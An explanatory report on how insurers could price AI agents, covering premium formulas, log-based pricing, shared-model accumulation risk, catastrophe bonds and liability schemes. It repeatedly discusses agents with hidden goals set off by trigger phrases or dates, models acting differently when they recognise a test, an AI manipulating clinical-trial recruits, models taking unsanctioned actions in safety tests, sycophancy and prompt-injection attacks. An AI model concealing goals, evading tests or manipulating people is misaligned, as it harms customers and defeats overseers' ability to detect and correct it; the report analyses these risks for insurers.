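In a test of 3,000 realistic conversations, the retailer's agent makes three refund errors, a rate of 0.1%. At that rate, a million conversations a year would produce 1,000 errors. Most cost about $80, which is below the deductible. If 2% of the errors become claims that cost the insurer $5,000 each, for instance because a customer sues over a refund the agent promised, the insurer's expected loss is 20 × $5,000 = $100,000 a year.

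The underwriter takes 10% off because the software around the agent limits each payment, adds 20% because the agent deals directly with customers, and adds 25% for losses shared with other policyholders. The result is $100,000 × 0.9 × 1.2 × 1.25 = $135,000. Dividing by 0.75 gives a premium of $180,000, of which $45,000 is the expected profit.

The policy would cost the retailer 18 cents a conversation. At the assumed price of $1 per resolution and Fin's average resolution rate, the retailer would pay its vendor about $760,000 a year, so the policy would add nearly 25% to the cost of the agent.

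The formula leaves out the insurer's own expenses, such as sales commissions and claims handling. If these took another 25% of the premium, the price would rise to $135,000 ÷ 0.5 = $270,000. Testing the agent can't show what share of errors become claims, assumed here to be 2%, because that depends on how many customers notice, complain and sue. An insurer would normally estimate this share from past claims, which it lacks. If the true share were 4%, the premium would double.

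Three errors in 3,000 tests also leave the agent's true error rate uncertain. It could plausibly be between 0.02% and 0.29% (a 95% confidence interval), which would put the right premium between $37,000 and $525,000 if everything else stayed the same. If testers ran 30,000 conversations and found 30 errors, the premium range would narrow to between $121,000 and $257,000. The extra tests would be worth paying for because automated conversations are cheap compared with a pricing mistake of this size.

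### What a clean test result allows

If the agent instead passes all 3,000 tests, the measured error rate is zero, so the formula gives a premium of zero whatever the other factors are. No underwriter would offer that price, and the rule of three is a more sensible starting point.

If the true error rate is p and the test conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)^3,000. The underwriter looks for the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

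(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) ≈ 0.001.

An agent with an error rate above 0.1% would have had a more than 95% chance of making at least one error in the test. Because this agent made none, the underwriter can be 95% confident that its error rate is no higher than about 0.1%. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of error-free tests, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

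An agent that makes no errors in 3,000 tests could therefore still make 1,000 errors a year. An underwriter who priced at the upper bound would charge $180,000, the same as for the agent that made three errors. The agent would need to complete 30,000 tests without an error to bring the bound down to 0.01%.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the testers wrote 100 scenarios and reworded each one 30 times, the 3,000 results might contain little more information than 100 independent tests, for which the rule gives an upper bound of 3%. If every test is in English and a fifth of the customers write in Spanish, the bound does not apply to that fifth. The calculation also assumes that the grader catches every error. If it misses half of them, the upper bound doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%.

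A hidden goal can violate this assumption at far greater cost. For the refund agent with the trigger phrase, the 0.1% bound holds for ordinary conversations but not for those that contain the phrase. If the agent can recognize a test, the bound also does not apply to live use.

An underwriter could add a separate amount for this risk. A 1% annual chance that the agent gives away $1.6 million would add $16,000 to the expected loss, and $28,800 to the premium after the same factors and margin. A 0.1% chance would add $2,880 to the premium, and a 10% chance would add $288,000. Ordinary test conversations do not help an underwriter choose among these three probabilities.

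### Underwriting questions, usage data and discounts

Underwriters work out the system factor partly by asking questions. Trout and colleagues recommend asking whether the agent deals with customers, whether it recommends actions or executes them, whether it works alone or with other agents, and how open-ended its task is. They consider questions about people among the most valuable: who is responsible for AI risk, what that person is allowed to do, and whether they can explain the agent's main safeguards.

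One sample safeguard is the "rule of two", which says an agent should have permission for at most two of three things: processing input from outsiders, reading non-public data, and either communicating externally or making important changes. The refund agent does all three, because it reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and pays out money. Requiring an employee to approve refunds could prevent the agent from doing all three on its own.

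Trout and colleagues suggest asking how often employees override the agent, but the answer can be hard to interpret. If the retailer's staff approved all of last month's 5,000 proposed refunds, the agent may have been right every time, or the staff may have stopped checking them.

Their list also includes where the training data came from and whether anyone could have tampered with it. This question is the most relevant to hidden goals, but a vendor can usually answer it only for the further training it did itself, and has to rely on what the model provider says about the rest.

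Trout and colleagues add chaos testing to the two main kinds of test. In chaos testing, testers break part of a system to see how the rest responds. For example, they could make the retailer's order database return wrong dates and check whether the agent stops, asks for help or pays every refund. Underwriters could also offer lower premiums to applicants that give testers deeper access to their systems.

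For exposure, insurers mostly use revenue or company size. These are poor substitutes for a count of how much an agent does. If the retailer only tried the agent on 50,000 conversations, the same formula would give a premium of $9,000. Trout and colleagues compare a usage count to the devices that record how far and how safely a commercial driver travels. They want model providers and cloud companies to share, among other data:

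- which model version the policyholder is using
- whether the provider's content filters are on, and how often they block a request
- how often the agent pays money, runs code or writes to other systems
- whether the steps that require human approval take place as designed

Such data could reveal an agent with a hidden goal once it acted, since thousands of refunds in an afternoon would stand out. This would save money only if someone checked the data and was able to stop the agent in time.

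Schneider and Szpruch, in *The New Frontier*, similarly propose premiums that rise with each API call or decision, with discounts for companies that can demonstrate good governance and monitoring. Szpruch also co-wrote the paper by Trout and colleagues, so the two proposals are not independent.

Insurers in other fields have tied premiums to safety. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, and that cyber insurers often give companies with excellent security discounts of up to 25%. A 25% discount would save the retailer $45,000 a year, which could pay for a fairly substantial safeguard.

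The discount should depend on how the safeguard works. Some products defend against prompt injection by looking for suspicious text, but an inventive attacker can get past them. A technique called CaMeL separates the instructions that control the agent from the data it reads, which gives a firm guarantee against some attacks. A daily limit on refunds would be worth more than either if the risk is that the agent has a hidden goal, because it caps the worst daily loss and an underwriter could then use a less precise estimate of how likely a hidden goal is.

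### Pricing from an agent's action log

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* starts from the log of what an agent did. The insurer prices an episode, meaning one customer's use of an agent for one task. An episode consists of the log, the assets at risk and the contract terms. The paper argues that a single price for an agent product makes little sense, because the same database command can be harmless in a test environment and ruinous at a bank.

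A program first sorts each action in the log into a class, such as reading, writing, sending a message, moving money or deleting. It then scores the action from five features: how hard it is to reverse, how much it could affect, how uncertain the agent was, when in the task it happened, and how clearly the log would link the agent to a loss. The score is

action score = irreversibility × weighted sum of the other four features.

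Reading a file is fully reversible, so its score is zero. The score for the whole log combines the average action score (60%) with the score of the most dangerous actions (40%). An S-shaped curve turns this into a probability of failure:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(3 − 6 × log score)).

In the paper's worked example, a coding agent fixes how a program reads dates and then converts a live database to the new format. Eight of its ten actions change nothing. The fix scores 0.081, and the conversion scores 0.621 because it overwrites live records without a trial run. The log score is 0.29, which gives a 22% probability of failure. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453.

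The premium also includes a charge for the tail loss, the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes, which is about $18,327 here:

premium = 1.05 × expected loss + 0.3 × tail loss + $50 = $12,324.

The result depends on small choices. The example bases the part that makes up 40% of the log score on the worst action alone. Elsewhere, the paper defines this part as the worst fifth of the actions, which would be two of the ten. Using two actions lowers the probability of failure from 22% to about 13% and the expected loss to about $3,800.

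Few companies would pay $12,324 to insure one database conversion. The paper's control rule would flag the conversion before it ran, and the paper assumes that an engineer's review costs $80, so the company would do better to pay for the review.

### How much the results show

The researchers tested the method on a simulated portfolio of 25,000 episodes with four types of customer and four types of task. The average pricing error was $17,700 per episode when the insurer charged everyone the same premium and $569 when it based prices on the logs. Under the single premium, customers with little at risk overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, while financial companies underpaid by up to $55,000.

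Some of this accuracy is built into the simulation. For each episode, the program drew a true probability of failure and created the log's features by adding a little random noise to that probability. It then judged the prices by how closely they matched the same probability multiplied by an average loss, so the logs already closely approximated the answer.

The single price is also easy to improve on. In the simulation, a failed financial task costs $501,000 on average and a failed document task costs $4,100, a difference an underwriter would notice without reading any logs. In the paper, prices based only on the type of customer and task also improved on the single price.

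Real logs are less informative. The researchers scored 5,000 logs of completed and failed coding tasks from SWE-smith, a public collection of agent logs. Given one log of each kind, the method assigned the higher risk to the failed one 63.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A neural network trained on the sequence of tools the agents used reached 67.6%, but an insurer would find prices based on it harder to explain to a customer. A failed coding task also doesn't necessarily cause a loss.

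An expert reviewed 300 coding logs and left 295 of the suggested labels unchanged, though seeing the suggestions first makes agreement easier. The expert fully endorsed the reasoning behind the loss estimate in only 53.7% of the logs and partly endorsed it in the rest. The expert could not confirm the dollar amounts, because they came from rules that the researchers had calibrated on public incidents.

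The researchers also used 1,000 of the coding logs to compare ways of deciding which episodes need a review.

| Method | Episodes reviewed | Tail loss |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0% | About $11,000 (implied) |
| Review whenever the agent uses a dangerous type of tool | 25.7% | $5,018 |
| Follow the recommendations of a panel of AI reviewers | 51.3% | About $3,100 |
| Review when the expected saving exceeds the cost | 18.8% | $3,069 |

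The last method cut the tail loss by 72% with the fewest reviews. Better prices alone did not reduce it, because a premium only changes who pays. The researchers used real agent actions but hypothetical losses, and they assumed how much of a loss a review would prevent. The comparison is reasonable evidence that selective review is more efficient than checking every dangerous tool, but the 72% figure would probably be different at a real company.

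A further simulation casts doubt on the premium formula. With the tail charge of 0.3 from the worked example, premiums covered claims and administrative costs in only 23.8% of simulated periods. Raising the charge to 1.0 increased this share to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought the insurance. The simulated insurer had no capital or reinsurance. A real insurer would have both and so would fail less often, but it would have to pay for them.

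The paper's main theorem concerns how much data an insurer needs. Under its assumptions, prices based on logs beat prices based on the product name once the number of comparable episodes exceeds roughly

B⁴ × R⁴ × d ÷ Δ²,

where B is the largest possible claim, R limits the size of the feature values, d is the number of features, and Δ measures how much the logs improve the prediction of losses. Twice as many features require twice as many episodes. If B doubles and nothing else changes, the insurer needs 16 times as many.

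According to the paper, insurers can price only agents with a defined role, meaning a fixed type of task and limited permissions. The refund agent would qualify because it has one job and a few tools. Insurers could not price an agent that may use any software for any purpose, because the list of relevant features has no clear end.

A defined role limits what an agent can do, but it doesn't ensure that the agent has only the goal its operator intended. The theorem assumes that all episodes come from the same distribution, so a year of legitimate refunds would mislead the insurer about how the agent will behave once customers learn the phrase that triggers improper ones. The paper excludes "agents that create new goals during deployment". It would deal with failures set off by a trigger through exclusions and new underwriting, not through the basic price.

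The refund agent's log might not help much even after the phrase had spread. Every refund is a payment that is hard to reverse, whether or not it was correct, so all refunds would receive similar scores. The paper assumes that reviewing a customer-support task costs $45. For an $80 refund, the review would pay for itself only if the estimated chance of an error exceeded 56%.

### Other academic proposals

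*Insuring Every Action* (2026) proposes to price each action before it happens. The language model suggests an action, and a conventional program translates it into a standard form, prices it, deducts the price from a budget, and then carries out the action or substitutes a less risky one. For example, if each refund an agent granted used 10 cents of a $100 daily risk budget, the budget would work much like a limit of 1,000 refunds a day.

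*Quantifying Trust* (2026) simulates an underwriter whose risk estimates contain errors. If p is the true probability of failure, fn the share of failures that the underwriter's method misses, and fp the share of safe jobs that it wrongly flags, the estimate is

p × (1 − fn) + (1 − p) × fp.

False alarms matter most when failures are rare. Suppose an agent fails in 0.1% of jobs, and the method misses 20% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of safe jobs. The estimated failure rate is 0.0008 + 0.00999, or about 1.1%, roughly 11 times the true rate. If the agent has a hidden goal that the method always misses, the estimate consists entirely of false alarms. Reducing false alarms would then lower the dangerous agent's price.

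The simulated underwriter also demands collateral, which it returns if nothing goes wrong, and charges a lower premium in exchange. With this kind of discount, the premium in the database example from *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* is $3,732, below the expected loss of $6,453.

*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) calculates a premium by adding charges for expected loss, losses under stress and expenses. In the paper's simulated market, language models choose among insurers' quotes, but fixed rules set the prices. Trout and colleagues multiply the charges instead. Adding them has the advantage that the premium for an agent with no visible errors can still include a charge for its worst case. The researchers weight the stress loss by 2.56, which they derive from two of their own assumptions, so an insurer cannot use the simulation to determine how large that charge should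 be.

### What insurers disclose about their own prices

Among insurers, Munich Re has published the most about its method, and much of that concerns systems that classify or predict. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the quality of a model and the stability of its performance determine the premium. The company's underwriters first examine how the customer built and maintains the model, then use its past performance to estimate how likely it is to underperform.

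*Insuring AI* (Prosiegel, 2023), a set of slides for actuaries, lists the performance data that Munich Re reviews, including stress tests and how results vary over time and between subsets of the data. Munich Re covers AI "errors above expectation", an idea that comes from reinsurance, where a reinsurer expects an insurer to have losses and covers the risk that they exceed expectations. A tool that always misjudges 1% of cases could therefore be cheaper to insure than one whose error rate averages 1% but varies between 0.2% and 3%.

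According to the trade publication Emerj, Munich Re estimates the probability distribution of a performance measure and uses it to set the guaranteed level. Suppose a tool's error rate exceeded 1.5% in one of the last 20 quarters and 1.2% in four of them. If the insurer would pay an average of $50,000 for each quarter above the guaranteed rate, a guarantee at 1.5% has an expected cost of $2,500 a quarter, and one at 1.2% has an expected cost of $10,000. Twenty quarters is a short record for such an estimate, and few AI tools have a record that long.

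Munich Re has also supported research on estimating errors. *An In-Depth Examination of Risk Assessment in Multi-Class Classification Algorithms* (Ghandwani, Sarna and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways to estimate the chance that a model misclassifies an item. One corrects the model's confidence scores. The other adapts conformal prediction, which uses the model's errors on examples with known answers to calculate how far off a new prediction is likely to be. *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms* (2023) addresses the same problem for models that predict a number.

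For instance, if a model values houses and an error above $20,000 leads to a claim, the insurer needs the probability of an error that large. If 30 of 1,000 past valuations were off by more than $20,000, the estimate is about 3%. Singh reports in conference slides that estimates from a similar method were cautious and varied less for better models and larger datasets. The insurer then multiplies the frequency of claims by their severity, as Trout and colleagues do.

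This approach can be applied to a refund agent only after someone has defined what counts as an error. Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI* (2024) proposes evaluating the model on one task, restricting what users may ask, defining false answers precisely and testing a representative sample of inputs. If a provider's update makes the underlying model worse, the insurer could pause the cover, change the guaranteed level or raise the fee. These steps depend on someone noticing or expecting the decline, so an update that introduced a hidden goal without changing the test results would trigger none of them.

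Michael Berger, who heads this business, said in Computer Weekly's *Munich Re sees strong growth in AI insurance* that the pricing approach works for any black-box model. That is plausible for error rates, since an insurer can count mistakes without understanding their causes. Berger's team applies the same method to discrimination by using an agreed measure of fairness to express it as an error ratio. An insurer can't calculate such a ratio for a hidden goal until the agent acts on it.

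Other insurers publish less. Armilla said at the launch of its warranty that an assessment takes a few hours and provides a basis for pricing the risk. That is enough time to run thousands of automated conversations, but probably not to investigate how a provider trained its model. The Lloyd's profile *Armilla AI* also mentions independent model evaluations and audits. In the Deploy Securely episode *Insuring AI in an agentic future*, AIUC's standard lead, Emil Bender Lassen, discussed how AIUC-1 affects insurance rates, but the episode's description gives no figures.

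Munich Re underwriter Peter Bärnreuther said in an interview for *Insuring Non-Determinism* (Deighan and Diesinger, 2025) that his team still assesses every case individually. Credit card fraud is easy to price because criminals make thousands of attempts a day, so the insurer can test a model thoroughly. Copyright infringement is harder to price because data are scarce. The policies last one year, and underwriters also consider how quickly the customer's team could retrain the model if conditions changed.

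Munich Re learned about that risk by insuring a model that detected credit card fraud. The model treated short-notice hotel bookings as a good sign of fraud. When Covid lockdowns began, ordinary customers also started booking at short notice, so their behavior no longer matched the data on which Munich Re had tested the model. The model made more errors, its developers could not retrain it fast enough, and Munich Re paid for several small losses.

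## Losses that strike many policyholders at once

Munich Re paid only small losses on the fraud model that the Covid lockdowns disrupted, but an insurer with a hundred similar policies might have owed money on most of them, because customers everywhere changed their habits at the same time. The chance that one cause produces losses for many policyholders at once is called accumulation risk. It is a serious problem for agent insurance because so many agents run on the same few models.

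### Why adding policies may not help

Insurance works best when one policyholder's loss has little to do with another's. Suppose each of 10,000 retailers has a 10% chance of losing $1 million in a year. No retailer knows whether it will lose $1 million or nothing, but the insurer can expect about 1,000 losses, or $100,000 per policy. If the losses are independent, the variance of the average loss is

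variance of one loss ÷ number of policies.

The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how far results typically fall from the average. It is $300,000 for a single retailer but $3,000 for the average across 10,000 retailers, so a premium of $110,000 each would cover the claims in almost any year.

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* includes a simple model of what happens when the losses are not independent. In an ordinary year, policyholders have separate losses that average *a*. With probability *q*, something they all depend on fails, and their losses average *s*. The variance for a very large insurer follows in four steps:

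1. As the insurer adds policies, individual luck cancels out. The average loss settles at *a* in an ordinary year and at *s* in a bad one.
2. The average over both kinds of year is (1 − q) × a + q × s.
3. An ordinary year falls below that average by q × (s − a), and a bad year exceeds it by (1 − q) × (s − a).
4. Squaring each gap and weighting it by its probability gives (1 − q) × q² × (s − a)² + q × (1 − q)² × (s − a)², which simplifies to q × (1 − q) × (s − a)².

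This part of the variance does not depend on the number of policies, so the insurer can't reduce it by selling more.

Suppose all the retailers' agents use one model, with a 1% annual chance of a failure that costs each retailer $1.6 million. The remaining variance is 0.01 × 0.99 × ($1.5 million)², which gives a standard deviation of about $149,000.

| Policies | Standard deviation of the average loss, independent losses only | With a 1% chance of a common failure |
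|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300,000 | $334,000 |
| 100 | $30,000 | $152,000 |
| 10,000 | $3,000 | $149,000 |

The common failure raises the expected loss per policy only from $100,000 to $115,000, but it greatly increases the money the insurer must have available. The formula from Trout and colleagues gave a premium of $180,000 for the refund agent. If 10,000 retailers each pay that premium, the insurer collects $1.8 billion, but in a bad year it owes them $16 billion. The shortfall is $1.42 million per policy, and it would be the same with only 100 customers.

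Someone has to provide the capital to cover that shortfall. If investors wanted a 10% annual return on it, that would add $142,000 to each premium, almost nine times the $16,000 expected cost of the common failure. Much of the appeal of low limits is that they reduce this charge. If the policy paid at most $500,000 for a common failure, the shortfall would be $320,000 and the investors' return $32,000.

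Spreading the policies across several models reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. If a third of the retailers used each of three models that failed independently, the standard deviation would level off at about $86,000 instead of $149,000. The insurer would also face a failure at a provider about three times as often. Nobody knows *q*, and CSIS writes that no insurer has yet priced the risk credibly.

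### What could cause many losses at once

The most obvious cause of simultaneous losses is a fault at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which together hold over 80% of the market. In 2025 OpenAI made its model GPT-4o more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because many users found it sycophantic. A refund agent built on such a version might give in to insistent shoppers more often at every retailer that used it. Trout and colleagues add that a provider can change many companies' risks by retiring a popular model, because vendors then have to replace it at about the same time.

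Agents also share software and computers. Insurance Times quotes a source who says AI can turn one vulnerability in shared software or models into "a portfolio-level event", meaning one that affects many of an insurer's policies at once. Researchers found a flaw that could have leaked customer data from every agent built with Agentforce, a Salesforce product. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply roughly 60% of the cloud computing that agents run on. An attack could also spread through a malicious message that makes each agent pass it on to others. Researchers have only demonstrated this, and no such attack has caused a major loss.

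A court ruling can also cause losses for many policyholders at once, without any technical fault. If an appeals court ruled that retailers must honor every refund their agents promise, many more errors would become claims, including at retailers whose agents worked as well as before. The insurer would face these claims even if its policyholders used different model providers. Trout and colleagues say that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring US liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s.

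Interactions between agents could also cause losses. In one experiment, two agents received the same scam and each correctly judged it fake. They then agreed with each other without checking, and became overconfident about the security of the system they were overseeing. Similar feedback between trading algorithms has caused sudden market crashes. Trout and colleagues believe that no more than fifty people worldwide work full-time on such failures among agents. The failures seen so far have been brief and have not caused catastrophic losses, so this is the least certain item on their list.

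### A hidden goal in a shared model

If a model acquires a hidden goal in training, every agent built on that model starts with it. For an insurer, this is a common failure, and *q* is the chance that a widely used model has such a goal and something triggers it.

Sharing a model also weakens the evidence from testing. If 10,000 retailers each test their agent and find nothing, the insurer has a great deal of evidence about ordinary errors but much less about the shared model's hidden goals, because all 10,000 tests could miss the same trigger. Upstream exclusions and low limits keep many losses from shared-model failures out of ordinary policies.

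A hidden goal might not affect every policyholder, because vendors train models further and surround them with different safeguards, which could weaken the goal or block the harmful action. Suppose these differences protect 70% of the 10,000 retailers in the example. The standard deviation then falls from $149,000 to about $45,000, which is still 15 times as high as it would be with independent losses. The insurer could ignore the problem only if safeguards worked at nearly every vendor.

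The losses also might not happen at the same time. If a phrase triggers the goal and spreads first among one retailer's customers, everyone else could learn of the problem from that retailer's claim, provided somebody works out the cause. The provider could then withdraw the model, as OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update. If the trigger were a date instead, there would be no early claim to learn from.

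Trout and colleagues report that most vendors keep a second provider's model ready, and they count this as protection against a failure at one provider. It works well for an outage, because software can detect that a model has stopped responding and switch to the other. An agent that pays improper refunds is still responding, so nothing would prompt the switch. The backup would be more useful as a check, for instance if it had to approve every refund above $100. Even then, the two models might share a fault, since an attacker could poison data that both providers use. CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models both took unsanctioned actions on the live internet during safety tests that the UK AI Security Institute described in August 2026. This is some evidence that different companies' training can produce similar behavior, though not that the models had the same goal.

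Not all policies exclude failures of the model. Cowbell's conditions for payment mostly concern what the agent did, and older policies with silent cover may contain no relevant exclusion. The lack of an exclusion is better for the retailer, unless so many policyholders claim at once that the insurer cannot pay them all.

### Layers of cover for the largest losses

Trout and colleagues expect that private insurers could, with difficulty, absorb a catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions of dollars. Current cover for model providers is much smaller. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025, and Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said the insurance industry did not yet have enough capacity for model providers.

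The most common model for larger losses is US nuclear insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, private insurers cover about the first $500 million of damage from a reactor accident. Plant operators collectively cover roughly the next $13 billion through contributions made after the accident, and the government backs both layers. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) argues that clear liability and compulsory insurance could also give AI insurers a reason to study rare disasters, as nuclear insurers did. Trout and colleagues say that nuclear insurers were rating incidents with remarkable accuracy by the 1970s despite very little data, and credit this partly to engineers who inspected the plants.

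According to CSIS, the comparison with nuclear power fails because a reactor accident causes damage in one area, while a faulty model could cause losses at thousands of companies. The US has about a hundred commercial reactors, in known places and under one regulator, whereas those companies have no regulator in common. Inspectors are also much better at recognizing a dangerous reactor than a model with a hidden goal.

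The industry layer would also be hard to copy. A hundred reactors share about $13 billion, or $130 million each. If five AI developers shared a $20 billion layer, each would owe $4 billion, and if the one that caused the disaster went bankrupt, the other four would owe $5 billion each. They would probably have to raise the money while investors were selling AI shares.

Dattani and two AIUC colleagues propose that developers prepare for such losses by forming a mutual, an insurer they would own jointly. Trout and colleagues point to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that helps the nuclear industry regulate itself. A law could encourage developers to form a mutual by making them share any liability that one of them cannot pay. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes such a plan and notes that many large US law firms already insure each other through mutuals, though they too compete fiercely.

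A mutual insurer would give its members a reason to check each other's models, but five members with similar products would spread risk poorly. Their losses would tend to be correlated, and pooling reduces variance less when losses are correlated.

### Catastrophe bonds

Investors outside the insurance industry could cover some of these losses. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate company, which holds it in safe assets. The AI developer pays the investors a yearly return. If a defined disaster happens, some or all of the money goes towards the damage and the investors lose it.

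The proposal assumes that investors lose an average of 2% of their money a year and want a further four to six times that amount for accepting an uncertain risk. The developer would therefore pay 10% to 14% of the bonds' value a year. If five developers each spent $10 million a year, their $50 million would support bonds worth about $350 million to $500 million. At most, these would cover about 3% of the $16 billion loss in the retail example. The proposal suggests that the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

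The bond contract also has to define the disaster that triggers payment. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but slow. A bond could pay sooner if the trigger were a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources. Like Munich Re's aiSure, such a bond would pay regardless of the system's goals, but its price might not reflect them. Developers with better scores on an independent safety index would pay less, even if the evaluators' tests had missed a hidden goal.

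Investors may also want more than 14%, because an AI disaster would probably hurt their technology shares at the same time. Trout and colleagues note that catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover and that their buyers would know much less about the risk than AI developers do.

### When a developer cannot pay

A company can lose no more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit has less effect as the possible damage grows beyond that. Legal scholars call a company that can't pay for all the damage it causes judgment-proof. Suppose a developer owns $50 billion, and its new model has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer's expected payment is only $50 million. A safety program that halves the risk is worth $500 million to the public but only $25 million to the developer. If the program costs $100 million, the developer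 would lose money by funding it.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes collecting the money in advance. Developers of models above a certain size would have to join a government program and pay a fee for each large training run, based on its estimated risk. For example, if the expected damage were $1 billion, the fee would be $1 billion. A $100 million safety program that halved the risk would then save the developer $500 million in fees, making it a good investment. The fees nuclear operators paid the government never gave them this incentive to reduce risk, because they were based on a plant's maximum power output.

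The government would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including developers. It would pay more for answers that are more common than respondents predicted, a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. For example, if respondents predict that 10% of them will put the risk above 1%, and 30% do, those 30% earn a bonus. In theory, respondents do best by answering honestly if they expect most others to do the same. To stop developers from understating their own risk, the government could ignore a developer's answer when it sets that developer's fee. The developer could then gain by exaggerating its competitors' risks, so the survey would need many independent experts.

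Of these proposals, only this one could readily price in the risk of a hidden goal that no test had found, because experts can judge a risk likely without having seen it. But the survey rewards answers that are surprisingly common, and there will be almost no disasters to check them against, so if the experts share a mistaken belief, the fee will reflect it. Trout acknowledges that no government could pay compensation after human extinction.

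In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil wants courts to make developers pay punitive damages after smaller accidents for having risked a much larger disaster. In the article's example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The developer would have to compensate them as well as pay the punitive damages. Weil would also apply strict liability, so the developer would owe compensation even if it had taken reasonable care.

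If *k* such warnings occur for every catastrophe that costs *H*, the punitive damages for each warning should be about *H* ÷ *k*. For a $1 trillion catastrophe and 1,000 warnings, that is $1 billion per warning, which the developer in the example can pay. With 10 warnings, the damages are $100 billion per warning, twice what the developer owns, so the incentive is again too weak.

Weil's own argument shows that hidden goals are a difficult case for this plan. A system that is more aware of its situation might behave well until it had a chance to achieve something larger. The better a model conceals its goal, the fewer warnings there will be, leaving courts little to punish. Trout also raises the practical objections that such damages might violate the constitutional right to due process and that juries would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened. Developers might decide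 that good lawyers were a less risky investment than safety research.

### Objections to government cover

If the public pays for the worst losses, developers may take more risks. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state support could leave profits private while taxpayers bear the losses, and could encourage countries to compete by weakening their rules. It adds that few scholars favor fully state-funded schemes, except where the government is closely involved in the risky activity. Weil objects to Price-Anderson on similar grounds because it caps what nuclear operators owe. A cap is reasonable if the purpose is to compensate victims, but it weakens the operator's reason to prevent the worst accidents.

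Requiring private money to cover losses first would reduce this problem. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes compulsory private insurance for developers, then an industry pool, and federal reinsurance only for extreme losses. CSIS prefers the same order and wants Congress to prepare a backstop now but introduce it in stages, because nobody yet has the loss data to set its size.

The law would have to define an AI catastrophe precisely. The drug company Merck lost about $1.4 billion in the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, and it argued with its insurers until January 2024 over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied. A dispute over whether a model had a hidden goal could take as long.

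A backstop may also be unnecessary. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about the insurability of AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, partly because existing policies already pay some AI claims. CSIS replies that an unused backstop would cost nothing, which is too optimistic because developers and insurers could take more risk as soon as they expected the government to pay.

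### What governments and insurers did in 2026

China went furthest in using insurance to promote AI. On 2 March, four government bodies issued 20 guidelines that made AI a priority for specialized insurance and called for a national system of risk reserves, with three pilot regions. Their stated purpose was to speed up technology adoption. CSIS contrasts this with the US, where regulators were approving exclusions and the federal government had no position on whether AI cover should grow.

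Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that by October the Trump administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. Eastland expects conflicts over who will pay. Stronger liability would make insurance more valuable to developers, but it would not increase how much insurers can afford to cover.

Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its stock market listing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity, and disclosed that insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so the warning is not a forecast. The head of cyber insurance at Liberty nevertheless called it "a signal" (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO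 warning on AI catastrophe risk is "a signal"*).

The US government already has a cheap way to learn more. Its terrorism insurance program has insurers estimate what they would lose in a hypothetical attack. AI Frontiers describes one scenario in which a cyberattack disables several cloud platforms. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes a similar exercise for severe AI risks. Officials could ask, for instance, what insurers would owe if every agent built on one popular model made improper payments for a day. The answers would help insurers estimate *s*, the size of the loss, and show which of them had too many customers on the same model, but would be almost no help in estimating *q*.

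## Experiments on whether tests can find hidden goals

To estimate *q*, an insurer needs a way to tell whether a widely used model has a hidden goal. Researchers have tested the available methods by training a model to have a hidden goal, giving it to investigators who do not know what the goal is, and counting how often they find it. The investigators succeed fairly often, but usually with more access to the model than a certifier has. Other experiments show that models behave differently when they recognize a test.

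### Four types of failure and the tests for them

Trout and colleagues sort agents' failures into four types. A reliability failure is an inconsistent result on a task that the agent can usually do, like the wrong advice from Air Canada's chatbot. Alignment failures, which include scheming, occur because an agent misunderstood what its developer or customer intended or is working against them. A security vulnerability lets an attacker exploit the agent's autonomy or tools. In their example, an autonomous agent found a flaw in Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey. Within two hours, the agent could change Lilli's database, including the instructions that governed the AI. Multi-agent failures come from how agents affect one another.

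Besides performance evaluations, red teaming and chaos testing, underwriters can use benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that give comparable scores for different models. Trout and colleagues consider benchmarks useful for spotting trends but too imprecise for pricing a particular deployment.

| Failure | Most suitable test | What the test could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performance evaluation | Errors on kinds of input that the testers left out |
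| Security | Red teaming | Attacks that the testers did not think of |
| Multi-agent | Chaos testing | Interactions with other companies' agents |
| Alignment, through misunderstanding | Performance evaluation, red teaming | Instructions that conflict only in rare cases |
| Alignment, through scheming | Red teaming | A goal that the agent conceals from testers |

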